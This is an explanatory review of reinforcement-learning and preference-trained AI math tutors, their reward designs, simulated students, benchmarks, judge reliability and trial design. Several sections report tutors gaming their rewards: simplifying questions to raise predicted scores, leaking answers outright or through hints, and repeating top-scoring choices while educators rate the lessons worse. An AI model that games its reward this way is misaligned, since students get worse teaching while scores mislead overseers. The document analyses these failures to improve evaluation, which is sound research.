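Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on math tutoring conversations. Crowd workers had played the tutors, and GPT-3.5 had played students who started with a wrong solution. The method has four steps:

1. Collect several possible tutor replies at each point in a conversation. One comes from the human tutor, one from GPT-4o and two from small Llama models.
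2. Use a knowledge-tracing model for dialogue to predict *y*, the probability that the student's next answer will be right after each reply.
3. Have GPT-4o grade each reply on a teaching rubric, which covers accuracy, hints, encouragement and withholding the answer, among other things. Convert the grade to a number *r* between 0 and 1.
4. Combine the two numbers, and train the tutor to prefer replies with higher scores.

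**Score** = λ · y + (1 − λ) · r

The researchers set λ to 0.5, which gives the two parts equal weight. If the scores of two replies differed by more than 0.1, the replies became a training pair. The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train the tutor, making the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

Students' predicted chance of answering correctly averaged 0.65 with the trained model, compared with 0.49 with GPT-4o and 0.45 with the human tutors. The trained model's rubric grade was almost the same as GPT-4o's. However, the model that predicted these chances had also supplied the training scores, so the tutor may partly have learned to write replies that this model scores highly.

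One example shows how a tutor can raise the score. In a problem about profit, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen, and the student has mistaken her $60 in sales for profit. GPT-4o's reply worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total, and the predicted chance of a right answer was 0.59. The trained tutor asked, "how much is $50 divided by 2?", and the predicted chance was 0.84. Both replies got full marks on the rubric, so their combined scores are 0.80 and 0.92, which are far enough apart to make a training pair.

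A student can answer "25" without understanding that profit is sales minus cost. Breaking a problem into smaller steps is often good teaching. Scarlatos and colleagues also report that most of their tutor's questions required more than simple arithmetic. But the reward doesn't encourage the tutor to make its questions harder again once the student is ready, because an easier question is always more likely to get a right answer.

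Two university students also compared the tutors' replies at 50 points in the conversations. On average, they ranked the trained tutor's replies as the most likely to lead to a right answer, but this is weak support because their rankings barely agreed (a correlation of 0.06).

### Rewarding the student's later solution

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on whole conversations to train a tutor, a version of Qwen2.5 7B. The tutor discussed hard math problems with a simulated student, played by Llama 3.1 8B. After each conversation, the student model wrote eight solutions to the problem, and *s* was the share with the right answer. Another language model checked the conversation for leaked answers and for an appropriate teaching style, and *p* was 1 if every check passed and 0 otherwise.

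**Reward** = s + (p − 1) · λ

Here λ is the penalty for failing a check. If six of the eight solutions are right, *s* is 0.75. The reward is then 0.75 if the conversation passes. If it fails, the reward is 0.25 with a penalty of 0.5, and −0.75 with a penalty of 1.5. When the penalty is above 1, a conversation that fails always gets a lower reward than one that passes, even if the student solves the problem every time after the failing conversation and never after the passing one.

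The researchers tested the tutors on 500 new problems, with a different language model checking for leaks:

| Tutor | Increase in the student's solve rate | Conversations that leaked the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 11 points | 29% |
| Trained, penalty 0 | 36 points | 90% |
| Trained, penalty 0.5 | 31 points | 25% |
| Trained, penalty 0.75 | 25 points | 11% |
| Trained, penalty 1.0 | 25 points | 18% |
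| Trained, penalty 1.25 | 29 points | 15% |
| Trained, penalty 1.5 | 21 points | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 33 points | 35% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4 points | 1% |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give the answer away. A penalty of 0.5 removed most of the leaks and reduced the increase in solve rate by only 5 points. Higher penalties generally reduced both the leaks and the increase in solve rate further, though not smoothly.

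The student model wrote its solutions with the full conversation about the same problem in its prompt, so the solve rate does not measure unaided performance. The model's weights never changed, so it could not have used anything from the conversation on a new problem a week later. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed test of transfer would measure learning better.

The leak check is meant to stop the tutor from putting the answer in those notes, but a tutor can hide an answer in a series of hints. Tutors trained with low penalties often stated solutions directly or asked about fragments of the answer, such as "2+3=?".

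Even the paper's example of good guidance has this problem. Someone pressed the square-root key instead of the square key and got 9, and the student must find what the right key would have given. The tutor, trained with a penalty of 0.75, says the answer would have been 81, adds that it isn't giving the answer away, and asks for the answer. When the student says 81, the tutor praises the student for working it out alone. The answer is also wrong, because the number entered was 81, and 81² is 6,561.

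A judge that rewards this style can also miss that a tutor hasn't found the student's mistake. Petukhova and colleagues tested the Dinucu-Jianu tutor on 1,000 new replies, of which only 40% were factually correct. GPT-5 rated 88% of the correct replies as giving the student something to do next, but only 11% as clearly locating a mistake. A smaller judge raised that 11% to 57%, so a tutor's apparent skill can depend heavily on the choice of judge.

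### Balancing several rewards

A reward that covers more aspects of teaching might leave fewer gaps. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to grade each conversation on eight dimensions: accuracy, not giving away the answer, completeness, managing cognitive load, asking guiding questions, encouraging students to reflect on their thinking, adapting to the student, and emotional support. An unfinished conversation gets zero on all eight.

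If a developer simply averages the eight grades, the ones that vary most have the most influence. Suppose conversation A gets 0.9 for not leaking and 0.5 for adapting, while conversation B gets 0.1 and 0.7. A wins on the plain average, 0.7 to 0.4. PEARL instead compares conversations about the same problem with the same simulated student, and converts each grade to standard deviations above or below the group's average:

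**Rescaled grade** = (grade − group average) / group SD

With only these two conversations, A gets +1 for not leaking and −1 for adapting, and B gets the reverse, so they tie. A dimension can no longer dominate just because its grades are more spread out. But a lead of 0.2 in adapting now counts as much as a lead of 0.8 in not leaking, which a teacher might reasonably disagree with.

Chang and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time:

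| Training | Average grade | Length in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example conversations | 81.5 | 6.8 |
| Adding reinforcement learning | 88.6 | 16.7 |
| Adding rescaled grades | 91.0 | 16.4 |
| Rounding grades to five levels | 92.1 | 15.0 |
| Adding a penalty for extra rounds | 92.9 | 6.9 |

Reinforcement learning raised the grades, but it also more than doubled the length of the conversations because the reward didn't account for the student's time. The last step fixed this but slightly lowered the grades for guiding questions and adaptation. It serves the same purpose as the time term in the learning objective.

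The grades in that table come from the team's own reward model, but an outside judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also scored the trained tutor higher than the original model, at 84.2 compared with 69.1. In blind comparisons, experienced teachers preferred the trained tutor to the original about two thirds of the time, counting ties as half, though they preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to the trained tutor. These results make it less likely that training only improved the tutor's scores from the reward model. However, they are still based on how the teaching looks to an expert, and experts can be wrong about what students will retain.

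### A higher score and worse lessons

An experiment at UNED, a Spanish university, found that a score for good teaching and educators' opinions can move in opposite directions. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, wanted to measure how well a tutor adapts its teaching to the learner. They gave the tutor a short description of a learner and asked for a sequence of five activities. For each activity, the tutor made five choices from menus of four options:

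- how complex the content should be;
- what kind of mental task to set, such as practice or connecting ideas;
- how much support to give;
- how the learner should take part;
- which approach to the subject to use.

Tables based on theories of learning gave each option a score between −1 and +1, depending on conditions such as the learner's knowledge and goal. The Pedagogical Adaptivity Index was the average score over all 25 choices.

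Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged +0.29 on 2,000 learners. To correct its weakest plans, the researchers wrote new ones for 589 learners by picking the highest-scoring option every time. Gemini's weights are private, so they couldn't retrain it and instead trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, to imitate the new plans. Thirty-one educators used a 1-to-5 scale to rate plans for 38 learners from before and after the correction, without being told which plans had changed.

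| | Index before | Index after | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 learners with corrected plans | +0.05 | +0.42 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| 8 learners with unchanged plans | +0.59 | +0.59 | 4.39 | 4.51 |

The cause is in the formula. Take one kind of choice, such as how much support to give. Let *c* stand for the learner's conditions, a₁ to a₅ for the options chosen in the five activities, and f(a, c) for an option's score in the tables. Then:

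**Score** = [ f(a₁, c) + f(a₂, c) + f(a₃, c) + f(a₄, c) + f(a₅, c) ] / 5

If a* is the option with the highest score for this learner, none of the five terms can be larger than f(a*, c), so their average can't be either. A plan that uses a* in every activity reaches this maximum, and including any lower-scoring option lowers the average. The same argument applies to the other four kinds of choice.

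For example, suppose close guidance scores 0.8 for a beginner, coaching 0.5 and independent work 0.1. A sensible plan might use guidance twice, coaching twice and independent work once, for an average of 0.54, while five activities with close guidance would average 0.8. The formula uses the same *c* in every term, as if the learner were still a beginner after four activities.

The trained model repeated its choices in this way for every learner, including 200 who were not used in training. It also gave all 200 the same kind of mental task, repeated practice. The score for that choice fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but the overall index of how well the model adapted to learners rose from 0.30 to 0.42 because gains on the other four choices outweighed the drop.

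The derivation is sound, but the fall in ratings may have other causes. The corrected training plans used stock phrases to describe each choice, and the model copied these almost word for word, so its plans no longer mentioned the learner's situation. Some educators may have objected to this omission more than to the repetition. Those who complained of monotony did give lower ratings, 2.2 compared with 3.2 from the others. Nobody rated the plans Qwen wrote before its training, although they were about as varied as Gemini's and scored about the same on the index.

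The index's validity was also doubtful from the start. Before the correction, educators rated the plans with the lowest and highest index scores about equally, perhaps because they gave nearly everything a 4 or 5. The researchers' conclusion that a valid measure can be unsafe to optimize is plausible, but the educators' ratings give little evidence that this measure was valid.

An obvious fix is to let the learner's conditions change during the sequence. When Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz rescored the plans this way, endless repetition was usually no longer optimal. The corrected plans' lead shrank from 0.37 to 0.07, but they still scored higher, so the index's ranking still differed from the educators'.

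The derivation doesn't apply directly to the three trained tutors above, although the UNED researchers suggest that rewards like Dinucu-Jianu's have the same form. Scarlatos's method scores each reply given the conversation so far, so the best reply can change as the student answers. The other two methods grade whole conversations, and a judge could mark down repetition. Still, before training on any reward, developers can follow the researchers' advice and work out what behavior would earn a perfect score.

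### Simulated students who know too much

Another weakness of the rewards for conversations is that the student is also a language model. A capable model asked to act like a beginner has to suppress what it knows. When it fails to, the simulated learner shows knowledge or reasoning that its assigned profile rules out, which *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls "competence leakage."

A language model playing a student can still use almost all of its own knowledge. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) describes a reading test on which real fifth graders in Norway averaged 69%. Language models told to answer like typical fifth graders who might make mistakes scored nearly 100%. Random guessing gave a spread of scores closer to the children's than any leading model did, and more capable models were less realistic.

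A simulated student that already knows the material will also seem to learn unrealistically fast. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used only problems that their student model had solved at least once in 64 attempts. The tutor could therefore raise the model's success rate without teaching it a new method, and a small reminder may be enough. Real students usually improve gradually with practice, a pattern that researchers have found hard to reproduce in simulated ones.

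This can teach a tutor to give too little help. In an invented example, the reward is the chance that the student then solves a similar problem alone, minus 0.3 if the tutor showed a full solution:

| | After a hint | After a full solution |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated student | 0.80 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Real beginner | 0.30 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 |

Training on the simulated student favors hints, while the beginner would do better with the full solution, even after the penalty.

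### Comparing them with real students

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, compared simulated students with real ones. They used about 1,900 online conversations between human tutors and middle-school students on Eedi, and set aside 382 for testing. At each of the student's turns, a model wrote what it thought the student would say next. The researchers then compared its message with the real one:

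| Simulated student | Same kind of message | Same correctness | Same error, when the real student was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simple prompt | 50% | 59% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1, with a similar conversation as an example | 51% | 60% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini, told how it would be judged | 58% | 59% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on real conversations | 67% | 57% | 7% |
| The same model, trained further on seven realism measures | 68% | 58% | 5% |

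GPT-4.1 reproduced the real student's error about once in 45 tries when given a simple prompt adapted from the one Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used for their simulated student. A tutor that trains with such a simulated student gets little practice responding to the mistakes it will see in a classroom.

Training on real conversations helped, but the best model in the comparison, a smaller version of Llama, matched only 8% of errors. The final row shows a problem that also appeared in the UNED experiment. The researchers rewarded the average of seven measures, and the model's errors became less realistic while it improved on the other measures shown here.

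Predicting a student's exact error is hard, since two students with the same misunderstanding may write different wrong answers. A simulator could miss most individual errors and still produce a realistic mixture of errors across a class. The low figures are a reason for caution, but they don't prove that a tutor trained this way will fail.

Other designs try to keep the model's own knowledge from affecting how it simulates a student. PEARL's simulator keeps a separate record of what the student has mastered, plans how the student will behave, and only then writes the message. Experts asked whether a message came from a real student or this simulator were right 62% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) asks the model to predict what a particular learner will do instead of playing that learner, because a prediction can use the right answer. Its simulated spread of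 students' accuracy was 2.4 to 8.4 times closer to the real spread than the best alternative's. That comparison covers answers to test questions, so it doesn't show whether the simulated learners would respond realistically to teaching.

### When would the reward be trustworthy?

There is still a good case for simulated students. Dinucu-Jianu's training used roughly 16,000 conversations per run, at a cost of about $400, and no school could supply that many conversations with children for each version of a tutor. Researchers can also return a simulated conversation to the same moment and try a different reply, which is impossible with a real student. A tutor may teach badly early in training, so it is better to catch its worst habits before any child uses it.

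A simulated student used to compute a reward doesn't have to be realistic in every way. Adak and colleagues distinguish realistic behavior, such as errors and requests for help, from a realistic level of ability and a realistic response to different kinds of teaching. The response to teaching matters most for a reward, because training depends on which of two replies gets the higher reward. A simulated student could write convincing messages full of spelling mistakes and still cause the wrong reply to be rewarded.

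PEARL's tutor improved by 11 to 15 points with each of three simulated students, which suggests that it didn't just exploit one of them. But all three rely on language models and could share flaws. *StudentSim* (2026) notes that controlled studies that give real students the same guidance could show how closely a simulator matches an individual's response.

Some experiments with real students can already be used to test a simulator. In Asher's experiment, personal explanations had no detectable advantage over a general one, so a simulator that predicted a large benefit from them would be suspect, at least for that kind of problem. Developers would need to compare the simulator's predictions with many such results, including some that its designers had never seen.

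They would also need to repeat the check after training, because a tutor may learn to write replies unlike any in the original comparisons. The final check is a test that real students take without help some time after tutoring. A simple trial with two equal groups needs about 1,400 students in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.15 SD. Running a trial that large to score every reply during training would be impractical, but a school system could run one for a finished tutor.

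## How should an AI tutor be evaluated?

A trial large enough to detect a modest gain in learning can require many schools and most of a year. Most researchers who build language-model tutors therefore measure something that takes less time, such as how good the replies look to a rater. Adak and colleagues sorted 88 studies of these tutors by the strongest claim about learners each one supports.

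### Five levels of evidence

| Level | What the study gives evidence of | Studies that stop here | Studies that get at least this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reply quality | A reply or a component works as intended | 12 | 88 |
| 2. Teaching quality | The tutor follows good teaching practice | 49 | 76 |
| 3. Effect on the task | A real or simulated student does better, or acts differently, during the task | 17 | 27 |
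| 4. Human learning | Real students gain on a test | 9 | 10 |
| 5. Transfer or retention | Real students succeed on new problems or after a delay | 1 | 1 |

In 14 of the 20 studies with an explicit model of the learner, the tutor used that model to choose what to do next. Ten studies measured human learning.

Many of the papers present a way to trace knowledge, grade replies or simulate students, and don't claim to show that anyone learned, so these figures are not failure rates. But researchers also rarely measured human learning in studies that come closer to such a claim. They did so for only 10 of the 62 tutors with an explicit teaching strategy.

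A study can reach a high level and still show a small effect or be poorly done. The only study at the top level, the NUMI trial, found at best a marginal gain from its AI tutor a week after practice. Results at a lower level can also mislead. In a 2024 study that Adak and colleagues describe, the tutor Ruffle&Riley kept students more engaged than reading did, but gave them no significant short-term advantage in learning.

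The counts depend on which studies Adak and colleagues included and how they coded them. Their 88 studies leave out the Turkish high-school trial and LearnLM's trial with Eedi, both of which tested real students. They also list Borchers and Shou's study among the 14 in which the tutor acts on its model of the learner, although it found little sign that language models did this. A few changes like these wouldn't alter the overall pattern.

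### What the benchmarks score

Developers usually compare tutors on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring method. Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) built *MathTutorBench*, which scores language models using a reward model trained to tell expert teachers' replies from novices'. They found that skill at solving problems doesn't necessarily make a model good at teaching. The score measures how much a reply resembles an expert's, so a reply can score well without suiting the particular student.

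MRBench contains 192 math conversations in which a student has made a mistake or is confused. Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*, describe a competition that used the same approach on a larger set of conversations. Human raters answered "yes", "to some extent" or "no" to four questions about each tutor's reply:

- Does it recognize that the student has made a mistake?
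- Does it point to where the mistake is?
- Does it give useful guidance without revealing the answer?
- Does it make clear what the student should do next?

In one example, a student says that 5 times 6 is 50. The tutor replies that 5 × 10 is 50 and asks the student to try again, which earns a "yes" on the first question. But every conversation contains a mistake, so a tutor that told all students they were wrong could also do well on that question. The raters also judge a single reply, without finding out what the student does next. *KMP-Bench*, a newer test from *From Solver to Tutor* (2026), likewise scores replies to unfinished conversations, based on six teaching principles.

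Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, in *TutorBench*, note that GPT-4 already gets nearly perfect scores on MRBench. Their harder test has 1,490 examples in six subjects, including physics, calculus and computer science, and more than half include an image such as a student's handwritten work. The model must adapt an explanation to a student's question, assess a solution or give a hint. Experts wrote a separate checklist for each example, with 3 to 39 criteria, and Claude Sonnet 4 decides which ones the reply meets:

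**Score** = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights

Important criteria have a weight of 5, minor ones 1, and serious faults −5. In one example, the task is to give a hint on finding the mean and standard deviation of students' study hours. Three of its criteria are explaining why one takes the square root of the variance (5), using clear formatting (1) and revealing the final answer (−5). On these three alone, a clearly formatted reply that explains the square root scores 6 out of 6, or 1 out of 6 if it also reveals the answer. A one-line question about whether the student's mean includes every group scores 0, though it may be the better hint for someone still working on the mean.

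OpenAI's study mode scored 46.9% on Srinivasa and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 55.3% for ordinary GPT-5, partly because it often gave a partial reply and ended with a question. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark isn't suited to such replies. Study mode's complete replies also met fewer criteria because they were shorter.

Scale Labs' *TutorBench* leaderboard gives these scores, among others:

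| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 56.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.1% |

Each score has a margin of error of about one point. Apart from Muse Spark, models from 2026 did about as well as the best models from mid-2025. Tutoring may have hardly improved, or the checklists may reward something other than what developers have been improving. The leaderboard doesn't include the leading models of late 2026. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* page lists GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 on other tests, but doesn't list TutorBench.

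Srinivasa and colleagues kept an example in their benchmark only if at least three of five models scored below 50% on it, so the benchmark consists of cases that were hard for models in 2025. A score of 55% therefore doesn't mean that a model fails nearly half the time in ordinary tutoring.

All of these tests cover one reply or a short exchange. EduClaw-Bench instead runs for 30 simulated days, with simulated learners based on real knowledge-tracing data. Systems have to remember a learner's progress, space out practice and stick to a strategy, none of which a single reply can test. *New Tutoring Benchmarks Continue to Reveal Gaps in AI Models*, from the newsletter Edtech Insiders, reports that almost none of the systems tested, including some built on GPT-5.5, kept up strong tutoring for all 30 days. But Adak and colleagues warn that small errors in a simulated student can accumulate over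 a long run, so a system might fail with the simulation and succeed with a child, or the reverse.

*DeepTutor* (2026) introduces a different benchmark that is also called TutorBench. Each simulated student has a background, a purpose for learning and a list of topics they know well, partly or not at all. Only the judge, not the tutor, receives the correct explanations of the student's gaps. This setup is closer to real tutoring than one with a generic student, though the student is still a language model.

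### Model judges and human raters

TutorBench's judge, a Claude model, agreed with human experts about as often as they agreed with each other. Srinivasa and colleagues collected three expert ratings for each of 2,475 criteria. Pairs of experts agreed 75% of the time on average, and the judge agreed with the experts 78% of the time. The judge also didn't obviously favor Claude models, since the best one evaluated ranked below the best models from Google and OpenAI.

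If replies meet half of the criteria, two raters who toss coins will agree 50% of the time, so 75% agreement is only halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Kochmar and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. Their human raters reached 0.64 to 0.65. People who study tutoring therefore disagree fairly often about what a reply achieves, which limits how well any judge can match them.

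In the competition, more than 50 teams built automatic graders for the four questions. The table compares the best accuracy on two of them with always choosing the most common rating:

| Question | Best grader | Always the most common rating |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the mistake | 88% | 74% |
| Locates the mistake | 77% | 58% |

The organizers ranked teams by macro F1, which gives rare ratings as much influence as common ones. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the best scores were 72 for recognizing a mistake, 60 for locating it and 58 for guidance. Graders were much better at identifying which of nine tutors had written a reply, with a best score of 97. A grader can therefore detect a tutor's style far more reliably than the quality of its guidance, and a grader biased toward one style could favor the tutor that uses it.

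An invented example shows how much harm that could do. Tutor A really meets 60% of the criteria and tutor B meets 50%. The judge correctly passes 90% of the criteria that either tutor meets. It also wrongly passes 20% of the criteria that A fails and, because it likes B's style, 35% of those that B fails. Then:

**Tutor A's score** = 0.9 × 60% + 0.20 × 40% = 62%

**Tutor B's score** = 0.9 × 50% + 0.35 × 50% = 62.5%

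The judge is right about 82% of the time overall, but it ranks the tutors in the wrong order. More test cases wouldn't fix this, because they reduce random errors but not a consistent bias. Developers should check a judge's agreement with teachers separately for each tutor and for good and bad replies. Even a perfect match with teachers' ratings would be evidence only of teaching quality, the second level.

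### Changing only the student

A quick test can check whether the tutor adapts to the individual student, which most benchmarks leave out. The tester writes pairs of conversations that are identical except for one fact about the student. Teachers decide in advance what the tutor should do in each version.

Take the equation 4x − 2 = 6 again:

| What differs between the two versions | What the tutor should do |
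|---|---|
| The student writes "4x = 4" or "4x = 8, so x = 4" | Discuss the −2 in one version and the division by 4 in the other |
| The student solved the last five such equations alone, or none of them | Ask the student to check the work in one version, and show a worked example or an easier step in the other |
| The student takes an unusual valid step or an invalid one | Accept the valid step and question the invalid one |
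| The student's name | Choose the same kind of action in both |

The last row is a control. Language models often word a reply differently each time, so a change in wording proves nothing. People who don't know which version they are reading should label the action in each reply, such as a hint or a worked example. The tester then compares how often the tutor chooses an action when it fits and when it doesn't:

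**Sensitivity** = share of students who need a worked example and get one − share who don't need one and get one anyway

Suppose tutor A shows a worked example to 70% of the students who need one and 60% of those who don't. Its sensitivity is the difference, 10 points. Tutor B shows one to 55% of the first group and 10% of the second, so its sensitivity is 45 points. A benchmark that included only students who need an example would rank A first, although A barely distinguishes them from students who don't. With 100 conversations of each kind, the margin of error for B's sensitivity is about 11 points, so a small team can run a useful version of this test in a few days.

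This comparison is stricter than those in Borchers and Shou's study and TutorMoments. Borchers and Shou measured whether replies changed, but not whether they changed in the right direction. The moments in TutorMoments differed in many ways at once.

The tester can also find out why a tutor fails by running it twice, once with only the student's past work and once with an added diagnosis, such as "This student can't yet solve two-step equations alone." If the tutor chooses well only with the diagnosis, it can use a diagnosis but can't make one itself, so a better student model might help. If the diagnosis makes no difference, a better student model wouldn't help this tutor.

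### Designing a trial

A tutor can pass all of these tests and still teach little. Finding out requires students, a comparison group and a test without help. For a tutor meant for a term of school algebra, each part of the trial guards against an error that earlier studies have made or risked:

| Part of the trial | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Random assignment and a pretest | One group may start ahead |
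| The same practice in both groups, with the AI switched off in one | Extra practice can look like a benefit of the AI, as it may have with Khanmigo |
| Equal time | A slow tutor gets credit for extra minutes of study |
| An unaided test right after the lessons | Help from the tutor inflates the score |
| Another unaided test weeks later | Gains can fade, as about half of Guru's did within two weeks |
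| Questions unlike those practiced | Students may learn a routine that works on only one kind of problem |
| A test the developer didn't write | Tests that closely match the lessons produce larger effects |
| Results for everyone assigned | Dropping students who ignored the tutor makes it look better |
| Results by earlier attainment | An average gain can hide a loss for weaker students |

The right comparison group depends on the question. A developer can find out what the AI adds by comparing students who use the tutor with students who practice without AI. A school that would otherwise spend those hours on ordinary lessons also needs a third group that gets those lessons.

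Giving both groups equal time takes some care. If students spend 15 minutes of each lesson talking with the tutor, the comparison group should get 15 more minutes of problems. Homework time also counts, since a tutor can shorten it.

Taking the immediate test can raise scores on the delayed one, because recalling something helps people remember it. Researchers can account for this by having a randomly chosen half of each group skip the immediate test. The delayed test should use new questions, some on the practiced skills and some that require students to apply those skills in an unfamiliar way. Researchers should report scores on the two kinds of question separately, since a student can remember a method for months without being able to adapt it.

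Before the trial starts, the researchers should announce which result matters most and which students they will exclude. The average score on the delayed outside test is a good choice for the main result. In Taipei, an unplanned exclusion determined whether the gain was statistically significant or just missed the usual cutoff. Students who stop using the tutor should still take the final tests, and the researchers should report how many in each group didn't take them.

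### How many students it takes

For a trial that assigns students individually, with equal groups and no adjustment for the pretest, the number needed to detect an effect of *d* standard deviations is:

**Students per group** = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. An effect of 0.15 SD therefore requires 15.7 / 0.0225, or about 700 students per group.

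Schools often have to assign whole classes. Students in the same class share a teacher and tend to have similar scores, so each additional classmate adds less information. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With *m* students per class, the number needed grows by this factor:

**Multiplier for whole classes** = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With classes of 25 and an intraclass correlation of 0.15, the multiplier is 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6. Each group then needs about 3,200 students, or 128 classes.

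| Effect to detect | Students per group, assigned individually | Students per group, assigned by class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 SD | 700 | 3,200 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 7,200 |
| 0.06 SD | 4,360 | 20,000 |

The last row matters because recent school trials have found effects of about that size. The Khanmigo trial is one, and Stanford SCALE lists another, an August 2026 trial in which offering students virtual tutoring alongside Khan Academy raised math scores by 0.055 to 0.06 SD. A trial designed to detect 0.15 SD would usually miss such an effect, so a null result wouldn't show that the tutor was useless.

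The same arithmetic shows why the Maryland trial was hard to interpret. It had 2,379 students but only 30 instructors, or about 79 students each. If ρ was 0.15, the multiplier was about 12.7, so the trial was about as informative as one with 190 students assigned individually. It could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or more.

If a good pretest accounts for half of the variation in final scores, both within and between classes, the trial needs half as many students, 350 per group with individual assignment or 1,600 with whole classes.

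Assigning students individually reduces the required sample even further, but students in the comparison group might use a classmate's tutor. Suppose 20% of them do, and benefit as much as the students who were meant to have it. The measured effect then shrinks from 0.15 to 0.12 SD, and detecting it takes about 1,090 students per group, still far fewer than the 3,200 needed when assigning whole classes. On these assumptions, assigning whole classes needs fewer students only if more than half of the comparison group uses the tutor. Assigning whole classes is still better when the tutor changes how the teacher runs the lesson, because that affects every student in the room.

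Comparing a tutor's effects on different kinds of student requires the largest samples. To detect a difference of 0.15 SD between its effects on the weaker and stronger halves of a group, a trial needs about four times as many students as it would to detect an average effect of that size, or 2,800 per trial arm if students are assigned individually. The trials in Berlin and Middlebury, whose results differed on who benefits, were far smaller. Results by earlier attainment are still worth reporting, because combining several trials may provide a large enough sample to settle the question.

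### What quick measures are good for

Developers cannot run a trial with thousands of students for every new version of a tutor, so they also need quick measures. These are most useful for rejecting versions. A tutor that approves wrong steps or gives the same reply to a beginner and an expert is unlikely to teach well, and a developer can find these faults before any student uses it. A high score is weaker evidence that a tutor teaches well, because a tutor can have none of these faults and still leave students no better off.

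Developers who replace the language model in a tutor that did well in a trial also need to check the new version. They can run both versions on the same conversations and compare factual errors, leaked answers and sensitivity to the student. If the versions behave similarly, the trial's result probably still applies. If the new version gives twice as many worked examples to students who don't need them, it needs a new trial even if a judge prefers its replies. Choosing a model specialized for education doesn't remove the need for these checks. In another benchmark, ELBench, neither of the two specialized models led in either education section, according to Edtech Insiders. The newsletter also reports that most education companies don't test their products on any of these benchmarks.

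A platform with many users can also test a tutor quickly on real students by randomly assigning them to two versions. It can then compare how many get the first question of the next topic right without help, as LearnLM's trial with Eedi did. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% takes about 1,500 students per version, which a large platform might reach in weeks. This doesn't measure what students remember months later, but a version that doesn't improve students' next unaided answers is a poor candidate for a year-long trial.

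A developer running a long trial can include two or three versions of the tutor and score each on the quick measures beforehand. If the version that judges liked best does worse on the delayed test than the version most sensitive to the student, the developer has a reason to trust the sensitivity measure over the judges' ratings when building the next version. Two or three versions are too few to settle the question, so developers would need to publish their scores and pool them across trials.
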